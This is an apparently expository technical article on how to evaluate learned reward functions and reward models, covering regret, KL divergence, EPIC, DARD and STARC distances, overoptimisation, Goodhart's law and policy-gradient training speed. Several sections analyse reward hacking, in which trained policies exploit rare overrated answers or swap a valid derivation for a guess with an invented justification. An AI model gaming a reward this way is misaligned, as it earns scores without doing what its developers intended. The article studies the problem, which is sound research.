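Parameter error gives the simplest guarantee. If a learner misjudges no answer by more than ε, its regret is at most 2ε, because to prefer a worse answer it has to underrate the best one, overrate the one it picks, or both. Learner Y, for example, underrated A by 0.6 and overrated B by 0.5, and its regret was 1. Under the Boltzmann choice model, the same limit on errors keeps every choice probability within a factor of exp(2βε) of the true one, so the KL divergence is at most 2βε.

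Small errors can add up in tasks with many steps. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that if two reward functions differ by at most ε at each step, the total reward of any policy differs by at most ε/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ = 0.95 and errors of up to 0.1 per step, a policy's total reward could be off by 2. Regret could reach 4, because the learned reward function could overrate the policy it selects by 2 and underrate the best policy by 2.

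Engineers more often need guarantees in the opposite direction. They can observe choices but not rewards, and they want to know what follows from predicting the choices well.

### Inferring the preferences of someone who is still learning

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare regret, KL divergence and parameter error in a setting where the person is also learning. For example, a viewer might try film genres over T evenings and gradually find out which ones they like. A system sees only the viewer's choices and estimates the viewer's rewards after each one. It succeeds on a metric if its average error per evening goes to zero.

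Whether the system can succeed depends on how the viewer learns. The weaker assumption is that the viewer is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average reward they miss per evening goes to zero. A viewer who picks a thriller every time satisfies this as long as no genre is better than thrillers. With three genres, the rewards could be 1/3 each, or 1 for thrillers and 0 for the others. The viewer's choices are the same in both cases, so the system has to give the same estimates. Since the two reward functions are 0.82 apart, every estimate is at least 0.41 from one of them, however many evenings the system observes.

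The system can still keep its regret low by copying the viewer. It assigns a reward of 1 to the viewer's last choice and 0 to everything else. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret exceeds the viewer's by at most 1, the most it can lose on the first evening.

The stronger assumption is that the viewer follows the Boltzmann choice model with steadily improving estimates of their own rewards. This viewer goes on making mistakes but makes costly ones less often, so the frequency of each mistake reveals how costly it is. The system can then work backwards from frequencies to rewards:

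r̂(a) = (1/β) × (ln frequency of a − average ln frequency over all options) + a constant.

Its average parameter error goes to zero, provided it knows β and some convention fixes the constant. A viewer who makes mistakes therefore reveals more about their preferences than one who always makes the best choice.

| Metric | No-regret viewer | Boltzmann viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Possible | Conjectured |
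| KL divergence | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Parameter error (largest single error) | Impossible | Possible |

Small parameter error already guarantees small divergence and regret, and for a single repeated choice, the proven result implies that the averages of both go to zero. The conjectures address the open question of how fast they do. The proven bound is weak when the viewer rarely chooses some option, because it divides by the smallest choice probability, and it applies only once the viewer has tried every option. The conjectured limit on total divergence, which grows with β√(mT) for m options, has neither weakness.

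The proof that low divergence is impossible for a no-regret viewer has a gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first show that the distance between rewards stays large. They then apply the inequality KL(p‖q) ≥ ½‖p − q‖², in which p and q are choice probabilities, not rewards. But two reward functions can be far apart and still imply the same choice probabilities, as 2, 1, 0 and 102, 101, 100 do, so a large distance between rewards does not guarantee a large divergence.

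The conclusion still holds, because the viewer example can be repaired. With β = 1, the viewer chooses each genre a third of the time under the flat reward, and 58, 21 and 21 per cent of the time under the peaked reward. These two sets of probabilities are 0.30 apart, so any prediction is at least 0.15 from one of them. The inequality now applies, so for one of the two possible viewers the divergence averages at least 0.011 per evening, however long the system watches.

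### How small a divergence has to be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a small KL divergence guarantees a small regret. Their argument has three steps:

1. Under the Boltzmann model, the reward lost by picking the wrong option is (1/β) × ln(p(best option) / p(chosen option)), where p is the true choice probability.
2. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, no predicted probability is further than δ = √(KL/2) from the true one.
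3. The option that the system ranks first has a predicted probability of at least 1/m, where m is the number of options. Its true probability can be at most δ lower, and the true probability of the best option can be at most δ higher than the system's top prediction.

If mδ is below 1, it follows that

regret ≤ (1/β) × ln((1 + mδ) / (1 − mδ)).

In the three-answer example from the first section, any learner with a divergence below 0.047 must have a regret below 1. Regret in that example can only be 0, 1 or 2, so such a learner must rank A first. (The exact threshold is higher, about 0.109.) All three learners have larger divergences. The bound limits Y's regret to 2.0 and Z's to 2.4, which rules nothing out because regret cannot exceed 2. X's divergence of 0.41 is too large for the bound to apply, yet X has no regret. A small divergence is therefore sufficient but not necessary for low regret.

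Regret also falls more slowly than divergence. The argument by Abdel Sadek and colleagues supports only a square-root relationship, with regret shrinking as the square root of divergence, though they state their result as if the two shrank in proportion. Suppose A is truly 0.1 better than B and a learner scores B very slightly higher. The learner's divergence is about 0.00125 and its regret is 0.1. If the true gap is 0.01 instead, the divergence is a hundred times smaller but the regret is only ten times smaller.

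The factor 1/β matters more in practice. Suppose three medical treatments are worth 2, 1 and 0, but people can barely tell them apart, so β is 0.01. People then choose each one about a third of the time. A learner that reverses the order, estimating the values as 0, 1 and 2, also predicts that people will choose each one about a third of the time. Its divergence is only 0.00013, but its regret is 2, the worst possible. Predicting choices well is therefore weak evidence about regret when the choices depend little on what is good for people.

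### A small divergence with a large parameter error

A small divergence guarantees even less about parameter error. Suppose there are two options, worth 0 and −5, and β is 1. People choose the worse option about 0.7 per cent of the time. A learner that values it at −50 predicts that they almost never choose it. The divergence of the learned choices from the true ones is about 0.007, but the parameter error is 45.

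If the bad option is truly worth −50 and the learner estimates its value at −5, the parameter error is again 45 but the divergence is about 0.29. The formula weights each error by how often the learner predicts people will choose the option. The cautious learner predicts that almost nobody will choose the bad option, so its error has almost no weight. The reckless learner predicts that people will choose it 0.7 per cent of the time, when in truth they almost never do.

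These errors matter once the options change. Suppose a learner must choose between a certain outcome worth −1 and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the bad outcome and a 90 per cent chance of a result worth 0. If the bad outcome is worth −5, the gamble is worth −0.5 and is the better choice. The cautious learner values the gamble at −5 and refuses it, so it does 0.5 worse on average than if it had accepted. If the bad outcome is worth −50, the gamble is worth −5. The reckless learner values the gamble at −0.5 and accepts it, so it does 4 worse on average than if it had refused.

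Which learner looks worse therefore depends on the direction of the divergence. In the direction that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, the reckless learner has the larger score. Log-loss on held-out choices estimates the opposite direction, where the scores swap, with 0.29 for the cautious learner and 0.007 for the reckless one. Because people almost never choose catastrophes, a test on ordinary choices would barely detect a learner that judges a catastrophe to be a tenth of its true size.

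Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound on parameter error is weak when any option has a very low probability. It multiplies the largest error in the choice probabilities by 2/(κβ), where κ is the smallest probability that either the learner or the true model gives to any option. This factor is about 22 for answers A, B and C, using the true probabilities, but more than 10²¹ for the option worth −50.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

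Some errors in a learned reward are harmless. Shifting or rescaling every reward, as in the first section, leaves the ranking of options unchanged.

Tasks with several steps allow a third harmless change, called potential shaping. Suppose a commuter can go straight from home to the office or stop at a café, and γ is 0.9. We add 9 to the reward for going from home to the café and subtract 10 from the reward for going from the café to the office. The second change comes one step later, so from home it counts as −9, and the two cancel. From the café, every route to the office loses the same 10. The best route is therefore unchanged, but the parameter error is 13.5.

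In general, potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and changes the reward for a move from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any route, every Φ except the starting state's is added once and subtracted once, so only that one is left, and the commuter cannot choose where to start.

No amount of data can remove this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that, when rewards depend on the state and the action, a Boltzmann decision-maker's behaviour determines the reward only up to such a potential. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that, as with single choices, only differences between actions affect behaviour, so raising the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount does not change it. Researchers therefore need a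 convention for picking one reward function from the many that fit.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that setting each reward to the logarithm of the choice probability always fits the observed behaviour perfectly. For A, B and C, this gives rewards of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Divergence and regret are both zero, but the parameter error is 4.2, worse than for Y or Z. In tasks with several steps, this estimate equals the true reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one, so it mixes how much someone likes an action with where the action leads.

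The mixture is good enough for some purposes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that rewards of this kind give the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the environment and the discount factor stay the same. For example, such a reward is enough to predict which of two delivery routes a driver would prefer in the same city, but predicting the driver's preferences after a bridge closes might require the true reward.

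If the discount factor in the café example is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the two adjustments no longer cancel. The café route gains 9 and loses only 8, so it looks better by 1. Adjustments a thousand times as large would make it look better by 1,000 and could outweigh every real preference. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that any mismatch in the discount factor, however small, allows errors of this kind in every environment where actions make a difference.

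The same happens when a system misunderstands what actions do. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where an attempt to step right is equally likely to end straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function could give 3 for landing straight to the right and 0 for either diagonal, and another could give −1 for straight and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so if the other directions follow the same pattern, someone on the slippery floor would behave identically under either. On a dry floor, the first reward function favours going right and the second penalises it.

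Some mismatch is normal with real people. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, whereas behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically. However, these theorems concern the worst case. They prove that some very wrong reward function fits the behaviour, but a real learning algorithm might never select it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates, for instance to simple reward functions, could avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward is among them.

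Comparisons are also ambiguous. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who do not always think carefully before choosing. The log-odds of preferring one answer are attention × (difference in reward) + default, where the default is a leaning towards one answer regardless of reward. If people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 1. With full attention, that fits a reward difference of 1 and no default, but it also fits a difference of −1 and a default of 2, in which case B is the better answer. Even if every default were zero, different levels of attention would imply different reward differences. More comparisons of the same kind do not resolve the ambiguity, so a learner could have perfect accuracy and zero divergence while ranking A and B the wrong way round.

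Changing the situation and seeing how people respond can reduce the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that such experiments could identify the reward. For example, watching the commuter after the café moves helps show whether they went there because they like coffee or because the location was convenient.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

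Raw parameter error counts all these harmless differences as mistakes. It can also be small when the learner is badly wrong. If the true rewards are 0.02, 0.01 and 0 and a learner has them in reverse, it gets every preference wrong, but its parameter error is only 0.028.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes the harmless differences between rewards before comparing them. EPIC is meant to compare rewards without training a policy, partly because a policy trained on a wrong reward can still behave well in one environment. The paper's example is an agent that has the same ranking as learner Z and fails once A becomes unreachable.

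EPIC first rewrites each reward function in a standard form that cancels potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently at random. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′. If shaping raises Φ(s) by 1, the original reward and the subtracted average both fall by 1, so the result is unchanged. The last term cancels any constant added to the reward. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised reward functions and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

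Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret, under the true reward R, of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true rewards. K measures how well the sample of moves used to compute EPIC covers the moves that the two optimal policies make. It is never below 1 and grows if the sample under-represents those moves. A distance near zero therefore forces regret towards zero, and the result also holds in new environments if the sample covers the moves that become important there.

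The bound is loose. Regret cannot exceed twice the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, so when rewards are similar in size, the bound is informative only for EPIC distances below about 1/(8K). For a uniform sample in an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, K can be as large as 4,096, in which case the distance would have to be below 0.00003. An engineer could not then use the bound to certify a reward model with an EPIC distance of 0.1.

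EPIC also needs rewards for moves that may be impossible, because it pairs states at random. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward for teleportation is essentially arbitrary, because the training data contain nothing like it. The paper's alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw next states that the robot could plausibly reach. In simulations of navigation and a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. The paper does not prove a regret bound for DARD.

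Limited data create a similar problem. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a grid of 100 squares. The grid has at least 10,000 possible pairs of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time makes fewer than 400 different moves. Both EPIC and DARD become unreliable when most moves are missing from the sample, so the paper adds further averages to the standardisation. In its tests, the resulting distance better identified when two rewards came from the same agent.

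### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues asked what a reward distance should guarantee. They define regret more broadly than the loss from one optimal policy. Suppose someone switches from any policy to another that scores at least as high under the learned reward. The worst-case regret is the most true reward that such a switch could lose, as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst available policies.

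A distance is *sound* if, for some constant U, the worst-case regret is at most U times the distance, so rewards that are close together are safe to exchange. It is *complete* if, for some constant L above zero, the worst-case regret is at least L times the distance, so rewards that are far apart always allow some harmful switch.

EPIC has a regret bound but is not sound in this sense, because the bound is relative to the size of the rewards rather than to what policies can actually gain or lose. Suppose two reward functions agree that teleporting is worth 100 in some directions and −100 in others, but disagree completely about walking, where the rewards are about 0.01. Teleporting dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to zero. But a robot that can only walk would go the wrong way every time and lose everything it could have gained.

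EPIC is also not complete. When an action can lead to several states, as on the slippery floor, moving reward from one of those states to another does not change any policy's expected reward if the average stays the same. EPIC does not remove such differences, and Skalse and Abate prove that they alone can push the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to the maximum. DARD is not complete either, because its last term can still include impossible moves.

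A defender of EPIC could reply that these are failures only in a fixed environment. Gleave and colleagues included impossible moves because they might become possible after deployment. They also observe that no distance can put a lower limit on regret in every environment, because all policies do equally well in an environment where actions have no effect. Which distance to use depends on the claim, since a sound distance can support a claim about one known environment, while EPIC supports a weaker claim about many.

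STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that are both sound and complete. A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and replace the reward for each action with the amount by which that action beats the policy's average result from the same state. This removes both potential shaping and differences that average out over next states. (Other methods that remove exactly these differences also qualify.)
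2. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The STARC distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors, meaning that one always lies between two fixed multiples of the other, such as half and three times. They conclude that STARC is essentially the complete answer to how researchers should measure the difference between rewards.

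That conclusion depends on accepting their definition of regret, and two distances that agree up to constant factors can still rank learners differently. If one distance can be anywhere from half to three times another, two learners at 0.3 and 0.4 on the first could be at 0.6 and 0.3 on the second. The theorems also don't give the size of the constants for a particular environment. They justify treating a distance near zero as safe, but they don't establish which of two imperfect learners is better.

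### Standardising the three learners

In the three-answer example, choosing at random earns an average true reward of 1, so the first step turns the true rewards 2, 1, 0 into 1, 0, −1. X becomes 10, 0, −10, which matches the true rewards after scaling. Y becomes 0.43, 0.53, −0.97, and Z becomes 1, −1, 0. With Euclidean distance, identical rewards score 0 and opposite rewards score 2.

| Learner | Standardised distance | Worst-case regret, as a share of the range | Regret when it picks its favourite |
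|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Z | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Standardisation corrects the assessment of X, whose raw parameter error of 20.1 was by far the largest of the three. But the standardised distance still disagrees with ordinary regret, under which Y is worse than Z.

The difference comes from the worst switch each learner could allow. Z gives C a value of 1, the same as a coin toss between A and B, which it values at (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The toss is truly worth 1.5 and C is worth 0, so switching from the toss to C loses 1.5 out of a possible 2 without changing the value under Z. Y's worst switch, from A to a mixture of 93 per cent B and 7 per cent C, loses 1.07. The distance correctly orders the learners by how much harm they could allow across all such switches. Ordinary regret depends only on the top of the ranking, where Y is wrong and Z is right.

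Skalse and colleagues tested how closely these distances track ordinary regret by comparing 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They measured the regret of optimal policies, which is closer to the last column of the table than to the worst case. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778 and DARD's was 0.782. A STARC distance built in the same way reached 0.856, and changing how it measured size and distance raised this to 0.873, which still left about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. Small design choices could also remove almost all of the correlation, which was only 0.052 for one variant of EPIC.

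The distances are harder to compute in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that differed only by potential shaping. The distance should have been 0, but their estimate was 0.90, probably because sampling noise always adds to the total. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite, so they ranked the rewards correctly, although the values were wrong. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC's first step can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparisons were meant to avoid.

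All of these distances also require the true reward or a substitute for it. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a reference reward to a large set of human judgements and measuring other learned rewards against it. If the reference is within 0.1 of the true reward on EPIC and a new reward model is within 0.1 of the reference, the new model is within 0.2 of the true reward. But nobody can measure the reference's distance from the true reward outside a simulation. They also suggest comparing reward models from different methods and trusting the largest group that agree, but models trained on the same human votes can agree because they share mistakes.

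## Proofs of what ranking accuracy leaves out once training starts

Held-out preference accuracy can be measured without knowing the true reward, but it tests a reward model only on answers that already exist. Training produces new answers and favours those the reward model scores highest, including answers it overrates. Liu and colleagues note that good predictions on the original answers therefore do not guarantee good behaviour on the answers the trained policy writes.

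Overoptimisation means optimising a policy for a learned reward so much that the true reward stops rising or starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes it as a special case of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers often attribute overoptimisation to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

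### A model in which accuracy determines regret

In the simplest model of overoptimisation, the learned reward of each answer is its true reward plus independent random noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, assume that true rewards and noise both follow normal distributions, with variances σ² and s². An answer with a high score is then usually both good and lucky. If a policy's average learned reward rises by 1, its average true reward rises by only

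real share = σ² / (σ² + s²).

Accuracy depends on the same two variances. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship numerically, but it also has an exact form:

real share = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)).

This is because the true and learned differences between two random answers have a correlation of √(real share). Two normal quantities with that correlation have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(√(real share))/π.

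In best-of-n sampling, choosing by the learned reward gives √(real share) times the improvement that choosing by the true reward would give, for any n.

| Accuracy | Share of the learned gain that is real | Share of the best possible gain obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

In this model, two reward models with the same accuracy have the same regret, and the true reward keeps rising with n. If the model were right, nobody would need a metric other than accuracy. (Accuracy here means agreement with the true order, not with noisy human votes.)

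Wen and colleagues' own simulations departed from the assumption of independent normal noise. They used several learned rewards to choose the best of up to 1,280 answers, with a reference reward model standing in for human preferences. When the number of answers was large, the true reward hardly fell with one reference model but fell noticeably with another under nearly every learned reward, although the accuracies were similar. Independent normal noise cannot cause such a fall.

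### Errors that optimisation seeks out

The model can fail when the errors depend on the answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. A language model writes each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the third 2 per cent. Their true rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the reward model gives some weight to an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third answer.

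If an evaluator samples pairs of different answers from this language model, 92 per cent of the pairs consist of the two common answers, which the reward model ranks correctly. It ranks the remaining 8 per cent incorrectly. At 92 per cent accuracy, the normal-noise formula would predict that about 94 per cent of any gain is real. Best-of-n sampling at first seems to confirm this, as the average true reward rises from 0.74 for a single answer to 0.84 for the best of four. The average then falls, because a larger sample is more likely to contain the rare answer. By n = 19 it is lower than for a single answer, and at n = 100 it is 0.47.

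The accuracy figure does not reveal this, because it would be the same if the errors were scattered harmlessly among similar answers. *R-Align* (2026) reports two reward models with similar benchmark scores, one of which kept improving a policy while the other made it collapse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers a theory of why performance rises before it falls. It proves, under its assumptions, that optimising a learned reward weakly enough can improve on current performance even if that reward contains little information about the true one, while a sufficiently capable optimiser of the same reward causes a catastrophe.

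Independent errors can also do damage if extreme ones are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors a policy can reach any average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose one answer in a million has an error of 1,000 and one in a trillion has an error of a million. A policy that writes the one-in-a-million answers 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 10 in learned reward at a KL divergence of 0.08. A policy that writes the one-in-a-trillion answers 0.001 per cent of the time gains the same amount at a divergence of 0.00015. In both cases the true reward hardly changes, and the KL penalty meant to prevent overoptimisation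 is very small.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them, and they cannot exist if the reward is bounded. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then the true reward rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for word sequences with extreme scores found little to exploit. Using the best of these sequences 1 per cent of the time would have raised KL divergence by 13.35 and learned reward by only 0.026. But they think errors in practice probably depend on the true reward, in which case their reassuring theorem does not apply to real reward models either.

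*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "benign" for the remaining case, in which optimisation stays useful. Thinner tails in the error distribution are not always safer, as a counterexample in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) shows. When heavy-tailed errors depend on the true reward in a particular way, stricter selection drives the true reward down to its minimum. Within that family of errors, the true reward falls faster when the tail is lighter.

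### Accurate rankings that teach slowly

So far the trouble has come from errors. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can also fail, because RLHF usually relies on policy-gradient methods, which need differences between scores as well as an order. These methods sample answers from the policy, make those that beat the policy's average score more likely and make the others less likely. In the simplest version, each answer has an adjustable number called a logit, and the policy chooses answers with probability proportional to the exponential of the logit. Training changes each logit at the rate

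probability of the answer × (its learned reward − the policy's average learned reward).

Suppose a policy produces A, B and C equally often. One reward model scores them 1, 0.5 and 0, and another scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. Both have perfect accuracy, but the initial push towards A is 50 times weaker under the second model.

A developer could multiply the compressed scores by 50, and developers do put reward models on a common scale. That does not help if the scores are compressed only for the answers that the policy writes. A reward model might give −1 to gibberish that the policy never writes and almost identical scores to everything that it does write. The overall range is then wide, but the policy is trained only on the narrow part. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures reward variance, the variance of the learned reward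 over answers sampled from the policy.

They prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a given amount, including the true reward, is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

In the example, the compressed scores have 2,500 times less variance, so the minimum training time is about 14 times longer. The difficult part of the proof is ruling out a slow start followed by rapid acceleration. When the variance is low, the gradient and its rates of change are all small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. Natural policy gradient would avoid this slowdown in theory, but it requires inverting a matrix with one row for every parameter of the language model.

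A less accurate reward model can train a policy faster than a more accurate one. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy with a separate logit for each answer, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some almost entirely inaccurate one makes it fast. With 100 possible answers, for example, the inaccurate model could score one good answer far above the rest and rank the other 99 in reverse order. It would order only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2 per cent, but the policy would still move towards the good answer, at a speed that depends on how often it already produces that answer.

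At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models give good training results and others give bad ones. Accurate models are usually less vulnerable to overoptimisation, so the theorem is not an argument for inaccurate ones. It concerns the early stage of training, before overoptimisation sets in, and it depends on the algorithm. Under best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the size of the gaps between rewards doesn't affect which answer ranks first.

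*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, proves that for a basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement in the training reward is at least proportional to the reward's variance. If that reward is wrong, high variance only makes the policy learn the wrong thing faster.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model depends on the language model being trained. Suppose a question has two excellent answers, a short proof and a worked example. One reward model gives a high score only to the proof, and another only to the worked example. A language model that sometimes writes proofs but almost never writes worked examples learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a language model with the opposite habits, even if both language models start with the same average true reward.

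These proofs assume exact gradients and, for the comparisons between reward models, a separate logit for every answer. The slowdown also appeared in ordinary training, where a language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly with a perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model than with less accurate ones. At first, it also improved faster with one learned reward than with the reference reward that defined success.

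### Errors that help

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain how a wrong score can speed up learning. In their example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all other answers −1. Suppose there is only one bad answer, and the policy starts by writing the best answer 1 per cent of the time, the mediocre one 59 per cent and the bad one 40 per cent. The policy's average true reward is 0.08.

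With the true rewards, the push on the best answer is 0.01 × (1 − 0.08), or about 0.009. The push on the mediocre answer is 0.59 × (0.8 − 0.08), or about 0.42, 46 times as strong. The mediocre answer takes over, and the best answer's probability drops to about 0.03 per cent. The best answer takes a very long time to recover because the push on an answer is proportional to its probability.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy's average learned reward is −0.98. The best answer then gets a push of 0.01 × 1.98, or about 0.02, and becomes more likely from the start, while the other two get slight pushes downwards. Under these equations, the policy takes about 400 times as long to reach the point where it writes the best answer 90 per cent of the time with the true rewards as with the wrong ones. Yet the wrong reward model's accuracy is 83 per cent, against 100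 per cent for the true reward, because it ties the mediocre answer with the bad one.

The error helps only if training lasts long enough. After a quarter of the time that the wrong reward model needs, the policy trained on the true rewards averages 0.74 in true reward, while the policy trained on the wrong reward model averages 0.07, slightly less than at the start. A developer with a small budget, or one satisfied with an average of 0.8, would do better with the true rewards.

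Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They sort errors by their effect on training:

| Error in the learned reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to write the bad answer |
| A bad answer that is likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall on the bad answer |
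| An answer gets a wrong score below the policy's starting average | Usually benign, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre answer that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial: the policy avoids stalling on it |

The fourth row is compatible with the earlier examples, in which rare answers ruined the policy, because the amount of optimisation differs. The proof requires the misjudged answers to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. If errors have size 1, answer features have length 1 and the tolerance is 1 per cent, the starting probability of the misjudged answers must be below about one in a million for one unit of training time, and below four in 100 billion for two. The theory also restricts rewards to between −1 and 1, which excludes the enormous errors that Kwa and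 colleagues consider.

The theory's main simplifications are a single prompt, exact gradients instead of estimates from sampled answers, and a linear softmax policy, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the answer's features. The theorem about delay also treats the answers as unrelated, whereas in a language model, training on one answer changes the probability of similar ones. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best and mediocre answers have opposing features, the policy may never reach the best one, but if their features are similar, the mediocre answer may be no obstacle.

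They also tested the idea on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose answers had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one if it got half credit for each, but it could learn both if it was rewarded only for satisfying both. In other cases, the model learned both constraints with half credit, and all-or-nothing rewards failed. For reward models, Shang and colleagues propose a "harm-aware" accuracy that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking when the rejected answers score below the policy's average, although its correlation with training results stayed below 0.4.

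### When the best policy jumps

A small change in a reward model can also change the best policy completely. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) distinguishes the best policy's value from its behaviour. Small changes in the rewards change the best achievable value only slightly, within the ε/(1 − γ) limit from the previous section, but no such limit applies to behaviour. Suppose two answers tie for best and the policy always picks one of them. Raising the other's reward by a millionth makes the policy always pick that one instead. If the policy had divided its choices evenly among ten tied answers, raising one answer's reward by the same amount would move 90 per cent of the policy's probability to that answer.

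A policy can jump between equally good answers without harm, but the jump becomes a problem when the training reward leaves something out. For example, a reward that checks only the final answer to a maths problem gives the same score to a valid derivation and a lucky guess with an invented justification. A small bonus for brevity could then move the policy from the derivation to the guess. The reward's accuracy at distinguishing correct from incorrect final answers would be perfect both before and after the bonus was added.

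Near-ties have a similar effect. If learner Y's estimate for A rose from 1.4 to 1.51, just above its estimate of 1.5 for B, its regret would fall from 1 to 0, but its parameter error would fall only from 0.78 to 0.70.

Xu proves that adding a bonus for randomness removes the jumps. With a bonus of strength α, a change of at most ε in the rewards moves at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)) of the policy's probability in any situation. For a single choice with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, that is 1 per cent. But the policy then keeps giving some probability to worse answers. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar smoothing effect, because the best policy under it has the same exponential form. Xu's results concern the best policy for a given reward, and a language model that stops training early may be far from that policy.

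### What accuracy and regret describe

A reward model's accuracy depends a good deal on the pairs used to test it. One of the reward models that Razin and colleagues trained ranked 76 per cent of pairs from a public dataset correctly, but only 59 per cent of pairs written by the policy it was going to train. Another scored 63 and 66 per cent, so it was less accurate than the first model on the public pairs and more accurate on the policy's. But accuracy does not depend on how large the gaps between scores are, which algorithm will use the scores or how long that algorithm will run.

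Regret depends on the reward model, the starting policy and the training procedure together, so a benchmark that puts reward models in a single order cannot predict regret for every policy. Kane's approach requires evidence that better ranking leads to better answers, and that evidence has to come from the policy and the amount of optimisation in question. As the example with the rare answer shows, a result from best-of-four sampling does not support a claim about best-of-100.

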